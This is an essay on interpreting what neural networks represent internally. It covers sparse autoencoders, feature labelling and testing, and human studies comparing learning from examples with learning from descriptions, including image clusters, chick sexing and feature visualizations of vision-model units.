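# Interpretable Representations Without Words: Images, Diagrams, Demonstrations and Long Descriptions as the Meaning of What an AI System Represents

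## What does it mean to interpret a representation inside an AI system?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts over many examples. Engineers choose the procedure and the examples, but nobody specifies what the network will pick out in an image or keep track of in a sentence, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. Much of this work involves stating what a particular pattern of activity inside the network stands for.

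Researchers usually state what a representation means in a word or short phrase, such as "dog heads" or "positive sentiment". A short label suits many patterns well, but it is an open question whether every pattern people can understand must have one, since people learn a face from a photograph and a knot from watching somebody tie it.

### Activations, units and directions

A network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) print one such list beside a grammarian's tree diagram of the same sentence. The tree shows the sentence's grammar, but a reader would recognise nothing in the list, which begins 0.15164, 0.30177, −0.016763 and has about fifty entries. A representation is a pattern of activations that carries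 information the network can use.

The smallest thing to study is a unit, which is a single neuron or, in an image network, a single channel, meaning one detector that the network applies at every position of the picture. Some units are easy to interpret. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each unit at a different orientation. In language models, the networks that produce text, units this easy to interpret seem to be rare. Researchers therefore treat the whole list of activations as the coordinates of a point, in a space with one dimension for each entry, and look for meaningful directions in that space. A direction is a weighted combination of units, in which some weights can be negative. A feature is one property that a network represents, usually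 as a direction in its activation space.

McCoy and colleagues give a small worked case. If the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then "dogs jump" becomes their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. In the general form that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use, the activations equal

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

where each W is the direction of one feature and each x is the strength of that feature on the present input. Plain addition has an obvious limit, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" add up to the same total. McCoy and colleagues get round this by combining each word with its grammatical role before they sum. Other evidence also counts against a universal rule. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat "one feature, one direction" as a useful approximation that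 holds in some settings, and they cite properties that networks lay out along curves and surfaces instead.

### Units with several meanings

One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a common element by optimising images to activate the unit, but did not find one. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, and no blend of these. Language models also have units that respond to unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron whose best possible label is a list, because it is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a web browser sends to a server) and Korean text.

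The leading explanation for why single units are hard to interpret is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks trained on artificial data. They gave a network five properties to store in two dimensions. When the properties occurred often, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent from 90% of inputs, the network kept all five, as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Each unit then responds to several properties, which makes it hard to interpret. For example, if the arrows have length one and the first lies along the first unit's axis, that unit responds to all five properties. It rises by 1 for the first property, rises by about 0.31 for each of the two neighbouring properties, and falls by about 0.81 for each of the other two.

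Superposition causes interference because every feature slightly resembles several others, but rare features seldom interfere because they seldom occur together. A large network has room for many features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, citing work showing that units with several meanings can arise even when a network has enough units to give each feature its own.

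### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

If features lie along mixtures of units, somebody has to find the mixtures. The standard tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to split the activations of the first into many features, few of them active at once. Its encoder takes the list of activations h and produces a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h by adding up directions, one for each entry of z, in the proportions that z gives. With the directions as the columns of a table D, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

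‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term measures how far the reconstructed activations are from the real ones. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, which penalizes the autoencoder for every feature it uses, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. If activations really are sums of a few directions from a large set, training the autoencoder to reconstruct them accurately from few features has a fair chance of finding that set.

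Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2024) reports finding up to 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from 2024.

The result is a set of unnamed directions, and a different run may produce a different set. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that these features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers change only the random starting point. They also describe a feature for words starting with S that stays inactive on the word "short" because a separate feature for "short" covers that word instead. An inactive feature is therefore poor evidence that the information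 is missing.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, propose giving up the search for one true decomposition. Biologists study cells for some purposes and organs for others, and on this view interpretability researchers should likewise choose the division that best supports the prediction or control they want. That seems like good advice, but it means that even a flawless account of one feature may describe something that another autoencoder would have divided differently.

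### From strong inputs to a tested label

To give a feature a meaning, a researcher runs a large body of text or images through the network, records how active the feature is on each item, and ranks the items by that activity. The researcher or a language model then looks for what the top items, called exemplars, have in common and writes a label. The well-known Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet got its name this way. According to Anthropic, it is active on mentions of the bridge in English and on discussions of it in Japanese, Chinese and Greek.

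The inputs that activate a feature most strongly can be misleading about the rest. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most inputs that activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature have nothing to do with the bridge, so the feature's name gives a false sense of security.

A label is therefore a guess that still needs testing. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies and graded the kinds of evidence that can support a label. They count selected examples as weak evidence. The evidence is moderate when the label correctly predicts which unseen inputs will activate the feature and which will not. It is stronger when those inputs include hard negatives, which are non-members chosen because they closely resemble members. For the bridge feature, hard negatives might be other red suspension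 bridges and other San Francisco landmarks.

The last step is an intervention: the researcher changes an internal activation and watches what happens to the network's behaviour. With a sparse autoencoder she changes z to a new list z′ and replaces the activations h with

h + D(z′ − z)

This adds only the intended change and leaves alone whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. When researchers strengthened the bridge feature, the model kept mentioning the bridge. McCoy and colleagues used their own method to make a more delicate edit. They gave a model the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and changed the position of "clever" in its internal representation. The model then continued as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

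Such results show that the edit has an effect, but not how the unedited network works. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model had not been using before. A researcher may also delete a feature that the network uses, see no change because a second pathway supplies the same information, and wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the feature.

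The curve units in InceptionV1 have been tested unusually thoroughly. Olah and colleagues rotated the example images and watched one unit's response fade as the unit for the next orientation became active. They worked out from the weights how the units detect curves, then built replacement units with weights set by hand and got much the same behaviour. None of these tests required the word "curve". They concern what the units respond to and how the rest of the network uses them, so the results would have been the same for a shape without a name.

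### Vehicle, content and the form of the explanation

Researchers use the word "feature" both for objects inside a network and for what those objects represent. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several internal objects that researchers call features, including single neurons, directions and the components of circuits (connected groups of parts that jointly carry out a computation). Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for things outside the network, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle, which is the internal pattern that does the representing, from the content, which is what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives the example of a map, where the lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content.

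The form in which people learn the content is separate from both the vehicle and the content. A guide can tell a walker about a valley in a sentence, show her a photograph or take her through it, and neither the map nor the valley changes. The vehicles in a neural network are never made of words. A language model's activations are lists of numbers, just as a vision model's are, so the observation that a network "does not think in words" doesn't show whether words can express the content.

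It is harder to say what makes a pattern represent one thing and not another. Williams and colleagues ask why a representation should count as being about cats when dogs or cat-shaped things might also fit. A researcher could look at the inputs that activate the pattern or at its effects on the output, but these can support different interpretations. Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to understand a content once somebody has identified it.

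### Three claims about representations without words

People who speak of a representation "without words" may be making any of three claims.

"Without words" may mean that the model handles non-linguistic input. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to images as well as to text in several languages. One of them, the Golden Gate Bridge feature, still has a good name in words.

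They may mean that the concept has no existing word. Olah and colleagues found units that respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse, smooth variation on the other, apparently as a clue to where an object ends and a blurred background begins. Nobody had anticipated such a property, and the researchers coined the phrase "high-low frequency detectors" for it, though it can still be explained in one sentence of ordinary English.

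Or they may mean that the explanation does not use words. You can explain a curve detector with a row of photographs to someone who already knows the word "curve".

These cases show that each claim can be true where the others are false. The second claim is the easiest to overstate, because something without a word may still be describable. Experimenters can test learnability by measuring how well people sort new cases after seeing only examples, and describability by measuring how well they do so after reading only a description.

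### Simply, completely and in words

The usual procedure assumes that a representation is interpretable if "it can be expressed simply and completely in words", as Huth (2026) puts it in the lecture slides *Interpretability in Neuroscience*. Huth presents this definition as "one possibility", then discusses systems that meet it because their builders start with features stated in words and turn those into a representation.

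The condition's requirements of simplicity and completeness conflict. A two-word label is simple but often incomplete, as the dispute over the bridge feature suggests, and few people would call a paragraph simple, though it may be complete. Definitions of what a network can represent are less restrictive. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct and reusable piece of information that "need not admit a natural human description". Elhage and colleagues don't define features as properties that people understand, because AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that is new to chemists. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, also prefer a definition that does not depend on human concepts.

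These are decisions about terminology, and they don't settle how many such features exist or whether people could learn to understand them some other way. Barez and colleagues note that most research still focuses on concepts people readily understand.

The four main alternatives to a label are images, diagrams, demonstrations and long descriptions. We can use the same kind of test for each, checking whether someone who has received the explanation can predict where the feature will be active, or carry out the operation, on a new case.

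Images can show what a unit represents, using either real inputs or pictures that a researcher generates to activate the unit strongly. For example, if a network that sorts pottery had a unit for one kind of crackle in the glaze, a researcher could explain the unit with twelve photographs of pots that activate it and twelve of similar pots that do not.

Diagrams show how the values of a quantity are related. In a hypothetical network that forecasts tides, the activations for successive hours form a closed loop. A drawing of the loop, with high water at the top and low water at the bottom, shows that the end of one tidal cycle is the start of the next.

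A demonstration suits content that is a way of doing something. Suppose one pattern of activity makes a language model cut sentences the way a particular newspaper editor would. The learner sees six sentences, each before and after cutting, and then cuts a seventh.

Long descriptions still use words, but they can include conditions that a short label leaves out. A hypothetical feature might be active where the writer of a letter apologises in a way that leaves the blame with the reader, but only if the reader has already complained. Someone who had only the label "apologies" would expect the feature to be active in many letters where it isn't.

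## Can people learn a machine's category that has no name?

In self-supervised learning, engineers train an image network on photographs without labels. The network still learns to treat some pictures as alike, and software can use this to sort a large collection into groups. Some groups match a familiar category, such as volleyball, while others match none of the usual categories, even though people who look through the pictures often feel that they belong together.

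People can find a theme in almost any ten photographs, so feeling that they see one is weak evidence that they have learned the machine's category. Asking them to name the theme doesn't help much, since nobody knows whether the name is right. *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) replaced these opinions with tests of learnability and describability, which people can fail.

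### Ten pictures or a description

In the learnability test, a participant sees ten pictures drawn at random from the group. She also sees two new pictures, one from the group and one from outside it, and picks the one that belongs. The score of a group X is

C(X) = E[z = h(R, x_z, x_{1−z})]

Here R is the set of ten reference pictures, x₀ is the new member and x₁ is the non-member. A coin toss sets z to 0 or 1, which decides the order of x₀ and x₁, and h is the participant's guess at z. E is an average over many trials, so the score is the share of correct answers. Someone who answers at random gets 50%.

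The describability test keeps the same pairs of new pictures but puts a written description D in place of the ten reference pictures:

C(X, D) = E[z = h(D, x_z, x_{1−z})]

Laina and colleagues let each person do only one description task per group per day, because someone who saw many pairs from the same group might learn the group from the pictures.

The second formula contains D, so a describability score depends on the particular description used as well as on the group. If people do badly, the group may be incoherent or the description may be poor. It would be hard to show that a group can be learned but can't be described in words, because a researcher would need a high score from examples and low scores from every description that a capable writer could produce.

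### Purity

Laina and colleagues took their groups from two self-supervised methods. SeLa sorts images into clusters while it learns. MoCo assigns each image a position in a space where similar images lie close together, and the researchers ran a standard clustering algorithm on those positions. Each method produced 3,000 clusters of photographs from ImageNet, a collection that people have sorted into 1,000 labelled categories. Neither method used the labels.

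The labels were still useful for choosing which clusters to test. The purity of a cluster measures how far its pictures share one ImageNet label:

Π = 1 − H / log 1000

H is the entropy of the labels in the cluster. It is zero when all the pictures have the same label and grows as they spread over more labels. A cluster split evenly between two labels has a purity of 0.90. An even split over 32 labels gives 0.50, and an even split over 126 labels gives about 0.30, which is roughly the purity of the least pure clusters.

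The researchers divided the range from 0.3 to 1 into seven bands and tested ten clusters from each method in each band. They made 20 tasks for every cluster and gave each task to three people, recruited through a website that pays for short jobs, so each percentage below is based on 600 answers. The non-members were random pictures from outside the cluster. People wrote the descriptions.

| Purity | SeLa, from examples | SeLa, from descriptions | MoCo, from examples | MoCo, from descriptions |
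|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 71.8% | 84.2% | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 94.2% | 95.3% | 93.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97.2% | 94.3% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 99.7% | 97.0% | 98.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 98.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 97.8% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

As a check, they tested 20 of ImageNet's own categories. People scored 99.0% from examples and 95.6% from the category's name. The gap may be partly due to ambiguous names such as "admiral", which in ImageNet means a butterfly.

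Above a purity of 0.4, people who saw ten examples were right more than 93% of the time, even for clusters that mix dozens of ImageNet labels. One SeLa cluster consists of babies, and its most frequent ImageNet label is "bassinet". SeLa and MoCo both tended to group dogs by fur, surroundings, activity or pose instead of breed. Their clusters also resembled each other more than either set resembled ImageNet's categories. These groups lacked a label because ImageNet's list did not include them, though English does have a word for at least one of them, "babies".

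### When a description beats the pictures

In the lowest band, people did better with a description than with ten pictures for SeLa's clusters (84.2% to 71.8%), but better with the pictures for MoCo's (89.8% to 78.3%).

A few words can convey more than the pictures they summarise, because a set of example pictures can fit many meanings and the description rules out most of them. Laina and colleagues give the example of "low quality photo". Many of the least pure clusters consist of blurry or grainy images. Suppose the ten reference pictures include a blurred bus, a grainy kitchen and a smeared bird. A participant will naturally look for something that the things pictured have in common, and may never consider the quality of the photographs. If she reads "low quality photo", she knows which property to check.

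Laina and colleagues also had software write a description for each cluster. On the same MoCo clusters, people scored 83.7% with these descriptions and 78.3% with the human-written ones, so at least some of the shortfall probably came from the particular sentences people had written. This counts against reading MoCo's result as evidence of content that words can't express. The researchers also point out that a description of a loose cluster may fit only some of its members.

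I think both differences are weak evidence about low-purity clusters in general. The 95% confidence intervals for pictures and descriptions do not overlap for either method, but they were calculated as if the 600 answers were independent, and those answers cover only ten clusters.

### How much the near-tie shows

In every band above 0.4, the scores from descriptions and from examples are within three percentage points of each other. If people could learn many of these clusters from examples but not describe them, they would have scored much lower with only a description. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that self-supervised networks contain many visual categories that people can see but not describe.

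This evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because a random non-member is easy to reject. If a cluster consists of sleeping dogs, someone who has read only the label "dogs" will still nearly always pick a picture of a dog asleep on a sofa over a picture of a geyser.

The automatic descriptions show that a description does not need to contain much. The software captioned every image, then chose for each cluster the caption closest in meaning to the cluster's other captions and furthest from the captions of other clusters. People who read these descriptions scored over 90% in every purity band above 0.4. Yet 21 different SeLa clusters received the same description, "dogs playing in the grass", so readers could not use it to tell those clusters apart. The software also described a cluster of felt materials as "tennis ball" and a cluster of black circles as "cup of coffee".

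Laina and colleagues ran a stricter version of the learnability test with hard negatives, which are non-members taken from the most similar other cluster. To find that cluster, they averaged the feature values of the images in each cluster and picked the one with the nearest average. When participants worked from examples, their scores fell to between 55.3% and 74.8%, and they often disagreed with one another about the answer.

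The researchers' main explanation is that the methods divide the images into too many clusters. There are three times as many clusters as ImageNet categories, so a cluster's nearest neighbour often shows the same thing, and even pure clusters that people find easy to interpret can score badly. The researchers therefore warn against judging a cluster's coherence by hard negatives alone. But people can see the difference between some neighbouring clusters. SeLa separated beach volleyball from indoor volleyball, and portraits of snow leopards from full-body views, and the automatic descriptions reflected both distinctions.

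A low score with hard negatives could also mean that the network separates the clusters by a real difference that ten pictures do not convey. Participants saw only members of the target cluster as references. If they had also seen ten pictures from the neighbouring cluster, they might have spotted the difference. The published results give hard-negative scores for examples but not for descriptions, so they omit the comparison most relevant to wordless categories.

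No published study appears to have repeated both tests on a model from 2025 or 2026, though some recent work uses parts of the method. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), people saw 24 images that strongly activated one channel of a network, or 24 from the channel's opposite extreme, and chose which of two further sets matched. The networks included an untrained one, which gives a baseline, but nobody sorted images from a description. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) had 72 people choose members of machine-found concepts, spot intruders and name sets of images. Naming shows whether people can describe a set, but not whether another person could use the description. *ConceptScope* (2025) found that descriptions by two AI models largely agreed, but it involved no human learners.

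### A correct description that does not help

Psychologists have studied human categories that are hard to put into words for much longer. Ashby and Maddox (2005), in *Human category learning*, list two widely used kinds of experiment. In a rule-based task, a short explicit rule gives the best results. In an information-integration task, the learner has to combine two properties, which have no common scale, before making any decision. Ashby, Smith and Rosedahl say the best strategy for this task is impossible to put into words.

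Rosedahl, Serota and Ashby (2021), in *When instructions don't help*, tried describing a category that has no name. Their 58 students sorted striped discs into categories A and B, with feedback after each of 600 trials. The discs varied in stripe fineness (x) and stripe angle (y). In the rule-based task, a disc belonged to A if x < 75 and y < 75, and half the students heard beforehand that A meant "thick and tilted". In the information-integration task, a disc belonged to A if y > x, and half the students heard beforehand that A meant "more thick than tilted".

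The instructions greatly improved accuracy in the rule-based task, where instructed students finished at 81.6% correct and the others at 65.1%. In the information-integration task, the two groups finished at 79.9% and 80.0%. The instructions also did not change students' strategies in that task, although fewer than half of the students began with the right kind, leaving plenty of room to improve.

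"More thick than tilted" is a short and accurate description. A robot that could measure both properties could use it to sort every disc correctly after adjusting the units. But people cannot readily judge whether a stripe is thicker than it is tilted, so the phrase is no use to them. Huth's condition that a representation be expressible "simply and completely in words" is therefore too weak if the aim is human understanding, because the description must also rely on comparisons that its readers can make.

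The uninstructed students in the rule-based task had the opposite difficulty. After hundreds of examples with feedback, only 3 of 13 were using a rule of the right form, compared with 13 of 14 students who had been told the three-word rule. People probably failed with the blurry photographs for a similar reason, since in both cases the learners were looking for the wrong kind of pattern.

The groups were small because the pandemic stopped the study early, and striped discs are much simpler than photographs. Psychologists also disagree about why the tasks differ. Ashby and Maddox, in *Human category learning 2.0*, report that many researchers accept separate learning systems, one that uses explicit rules and another that learns without them. *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* describes a continuing dispute with researchers who think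 a single explicit system explains the results. Whichever theory is right, the students learned to sort the discs, and a correct description did not measurably help them.

A low learnability score may not mean that people can't learn a category. Laina and colleagues gave people ten pictures and no feedback. If a network had a category with the structure of the y > x task, people might fail that test but still learn the category over several hundred trials with feedback.

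### Words can help people learn from examples

People who see only pictures may still be using words, so a high learnability score doesn't prove that they learned the category without them. Someone who looks at ten photographs of babies will probably think "babies" and sort new pictures by that word.

In *Finding categories through words*, Zettersten and Lupyan tested whether available names make categories easier to learn. People sorted discs made of three coloured segments, and the colour of one segment always determined the category. Some participants saw colours that are easy to name, such as blue and orange. Others saw colours that English speakers name inconsistently, such as a greyish pink called anything from "grey" to "light dusty rose".

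The researchers measured nameability from nearly three million answers to an online survey. Their main measure is the chance that two randomly chosen answers agree:

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / N(N − 1)

where N is the number of answers and nᵢ is the number of people who gave name i. If six people say "red" and four say "pink", D is 0.47. If the other four each give a different name, D falls to 0.33. The easily named colours in the first experiment scored between about 0.65 and 0.73, and the others between about 0.05 and 0.13.

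Over 24 trials with feedback, people learning categories defined by easily named colours averaged 84.0% correct, compared with 67.7% for people given colours that were harder to name. A second experiment changed which colours determined the category, so that the easily named pair was harder to tell apart by a standard measure of colour difference. The gap narrowed to 82.7% against 75.0%. Easily named colours also tend to be more vivid, which could explain part of the effect, so later experiments matched the colours more closely and also used shapes. In all seven experiments, people did better with the more nameable features. Zettersten (2023) found the effect again, though it was smaller in children than in adults.

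Learnability and describability are not independent measures, because people may learn a category from pictures by thinking of a word for its members. If participants were naming the clusters to themselves, that would explain the near-tie in Laina and colleagues' results. To check this, researchers could repeat the picture test while participants do something that occupies their use of language, such as repeating a string of syllables. If their scores did not drop, that would be better evidence that they had grasped the category without words.

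### What the chick sexers could not explain

Commercial hatcheries need to separate male from female chicks within hours of hatching. Professional sexers sort up to 1,000 birds an hour with over 98% accuracy, yet *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they claim to have no idea, in many cases, how they decide. The sex of a chick therefore looks like a clear case of a category that people can learn only from examples.

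Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) found in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* that much of the skill of sexing chicks could be explained in about a minute. Biederman had puzzled over a published set of 18 photographs, on and off, for almost two decades without seeing what separated the sexes. He and Shiffrar then asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks, to circle the important part of each picture. Carlson circled a tiny bump called the bead, which bulges outwards in males and is flat or concave in females.

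They put this on a single instruction sheet with sketches, explaining where to find the bead and comparing the male shape to a ball or a watermelon and the female shape to an upside-down pine tree. Novices who read the sheet improved from 60.5% to 84% on the 18 photographs. Others who took the test twice without instruction got slightly worse. Five professionals averaged 72%.

The novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on individual pictures rose from 0.21 before instruction to 0.82 afterwards. This suggests that the novices had learned from the sheet something close to what the professionals were using, although no professional remembered seeing simple diagrams like these in training.

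The novices had not become better chick sexers than the professionals. The photographs showed mostly rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live bird can press on the bead to make its shape clearer. The experiment also did not separate the effect of the words from that of the sketches. But it does show that experts' inability to explain a category is poor evidence that nobody can. The same caution applies to a cluster of images that everyone can sort but nobody has managed to describe, since people may just need to be told where in the picture to look.

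The bead differs from the striped discs because people can easily see whether a shape bulges once they know which shape to look at. Biederman and Shiffrar thought a simple rule would still fail for some rare birds, whose beads do not show the usual contrast. Sexers spend years learning those types one by one, and the researchers suggested using an album of photographs with the telling details marked to teach them.

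## How well do pictures show what a unit in a vision model responds to?

Researchers also use pictures to explain what a single unit in a vision model responds to. These explanations are easier to check than the theme of a group of photographs, because researchers can measure the unit's activation on any new image and compare it with people's predictions.

Researchers can search a large collection for images that strongly activate a unit, or generate a synthetic image that does. These pictures show what the unit responds to near its maximum activation, but they don't directly show how it responds to most images, where its activation is moderate or low.

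### Generating an image for a unit

A computer can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would alter a unit's activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain how to build an image from this information. The program starts with random noise, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats the step many times. This is gradient ascent on the input: the network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. The aim is to find the image x with the highest value of

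A(x) − λR(x)

and each step replaces x with

x + η∇[A(x) − λR(x)]

Here A(x) is a channel's activation, summed over every position in the image, and R(x) is a penalty for images that look unnatural. The symbol ∇ stands for the list of each pixel's effect, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and η sets the step size.

Without the penalty, or regulariser, the program produces noise and fine repeating patterns, which activate the unit strongly but don't occur in real photographs. Some regularisers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes noise but also discourages edges. Another method shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that a pattern helps only if it still activates the unit after these changes. Researchers can also search only among images that a second network, trained on photographs, can generate. This gives the most realistic results,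 but it may be unclear whether a detail comes from the unit or from the second network.

Synthetic images are useful because photographs mix what a unit responds to with things that merely accompany it. Dogs' eyes usually appear in dogs' faces, so photographs of dogs may not show which of the two a unit responds to, whereas a synthetic image can contain the eyes alone.

A single synthetic image can still mislead. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe a unit whose image showed two eyes and some downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. They then generated several images together and added a term that rewards differences between them:

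C = −Σ cos(Gₐ, G_b), summed over all pairs of different images a and b

G is a table of how strongly each pair of channels is active together, which roughly captures an image's textures and style, and cos measures how similar two tables are. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. The exemplars fitted this interpretation, and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. However, the extra term can itself add unrelated things, such as eyes, because it pushes the images to differ.

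One image can also blend several things. Because A(x) is a sum over the whole picture, the program can raise it by putting part of a cat in one place and part of a car in another. The result doesn't show whether the unit needs both or responds to either. Exemplars are better here, because a photograph of a cat and another of a car, each with a high activation, show that the unit responds to either one. Such mixed units led Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert to suggest that single units may be the wrong things to interpret.

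Exemplars also need variety. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes units that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and written text. If a unit responded to lighthouses in all three forms, a dozen photographs of lighthouses would wrongly suggest that it detects tall white shapes. The set would also need a drawing and a picture of the printed word, and the label "lighthouse" would then probably be a better explanation than the pictures.

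### What the word "curve" leaves out

The word "curve" omits most of what researchers know about the curve units in InceptionV1. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten of them in one layer. "Curve" describes all ten equally well, but the synthetic image for a unit shows its orientation at a glance. The image also shows two other preferences of these units, through contrasting colours on the two sides of the curve and faint lines at right angles to it.

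The exemplars were less clear. Many of the images that most strongly activate unit 3b:379 are clocks, so someone who saw only those might call it a clock detector. Cammarata therefore hand-sorted more than 800 images from across the range of activations, without seeing how strongly each one activated the unit. He divided them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve. The unit was highly selective for curves when it was strongly active. Images that activated it weakly often contained curves that were too flat or slightly turned.

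Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, so the researchers multiplied each level of activation by how often it occurs. An activation of 10 on a hundred images then counts as much as an activation of 500 on two. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's activity. The researchers suspect that much of the rest comes from mislabelled images, because faint curves appeared when they generated pictures of what had activated the unit in those images. But these pictures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they were made by optimising the inputs to a curve unit and might show a curve where a person would see none.

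Photographs don't come with measurements of the curves in them, so Cammarata and colleagues also drew curves of known orientation and radius. They used these to plot tuning curves, which *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes as showing how a unit's response changes as one property of the image changes. The plots show that each unit responds most strongly at its own orientation, that the units respond to a wide range of radii, and that colour makes little difference. Simple drawings can raise the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. A change in angle or curvature too small for most people to notice can also move the activation by several standard deviations, which neither the label nor a row of photographs would lead anyone to expect.

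When the researchers plotted a whole layer of curve units around a circle, they found gaps at some orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports curve features, found with sparse autoencoders, that fill such gaps. Even perfect synthetic images of the known units could have failed to show that a member of the family was missing.

Someone could describe all of this in a long paragraph, so the curve units aren't an example of content that words can't express. The pictures and plots are more exact than the word "curve" and probably easier to take in than such a paragraph.

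### Exemplars against synthetic images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was apparently the first paper to test whether such pictures help people predict the activations of units inside a network. Participants saw two photographs, one from near the top of a unit's activation range and one from near the bottom, and chose which they thought activated the unit strongly. On either side were reference pictures, some that activate the unit strongly and some that activate it weakly. The reference pictures were either all exemplars or all synthetic.

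In the first experiment, ten people were right 92% of the time with exemplars, 82% with synthetic images and close to 50% with no reference pictures. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with exemplars than with synthetic images. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 91% of the time with exemplars and 72% with synthetic images. When people saw only one strongly activating picture, they scored 73% if it was an exemplar and about 65% if it was synthetic. People who knew about such networks did no better than people who didn't. Using units known for their clear synthetic images, rather than units picked at random, also made little difference.

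The test images were photographs, like the exemplars, which may seem to have given exemplars an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural images. But the test has another weakness, because someone who sees nine photographs of dogs and then picks the new photograph of a dog will be right whether the unit responds to dogs, to their eyes or to the lawns behind them.

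Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a test that separates these possibilities. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, covering a different part of each with a square patch. They placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. For example, if the unit responds to eyes and the photograph shows a dog, the right choice is the copy in which the dog's eyes are visible.

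The researchers recruited 323 people online. Each person saw nine exemplars, nine synthetic images, a mixture of the two, exemplars with everything blurred except the important part, or no reference pictures. People were right 60% of the time without pictures and between 66% and 68% with any kind of picture. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better. Always choosing the copy whose main object is easier to see, which ignores the unit altogether, scored 63%.

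People therefore learned little from the pictures about which part of a photograph mattered. Synthetic images helped no more than exemplars, although isolating the cause is supposed to be their main advantage. Results varied between units, and one that apparently responded to something yellow and black was fairly easy for people. A square patch of fixed size is also crude, because it may cover only part of what the unit responds to.

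### Larger networks and harder photographs

A larger network can give more features their own unit, so its units might be easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 people, who chose between two photographs as in the study by Borowski and colleagues. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million.

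With exemplars, people scored about 80% on every network. They scored slightly lower on the newest designs than on InceptionV1, which was almost a decade old. Exemplars helped people more than synthetic images did on every network tested with both. Synthetic images were more helpful for a network trained to resist tiny deceptive changes to its input than for its ordinary counterpart, but they were still less helpful than exemplars.

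The 80% accuracy depended on using the most extreme photographs. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which activate the unit more strongly than about 99% of photographs do. Accuracy dropped sharply with exemplars and fell almost to chance with synthetic images. People had mostly learned to recognise the images that activate the unit most strongly, which helped them much less with slightly weaker ones.

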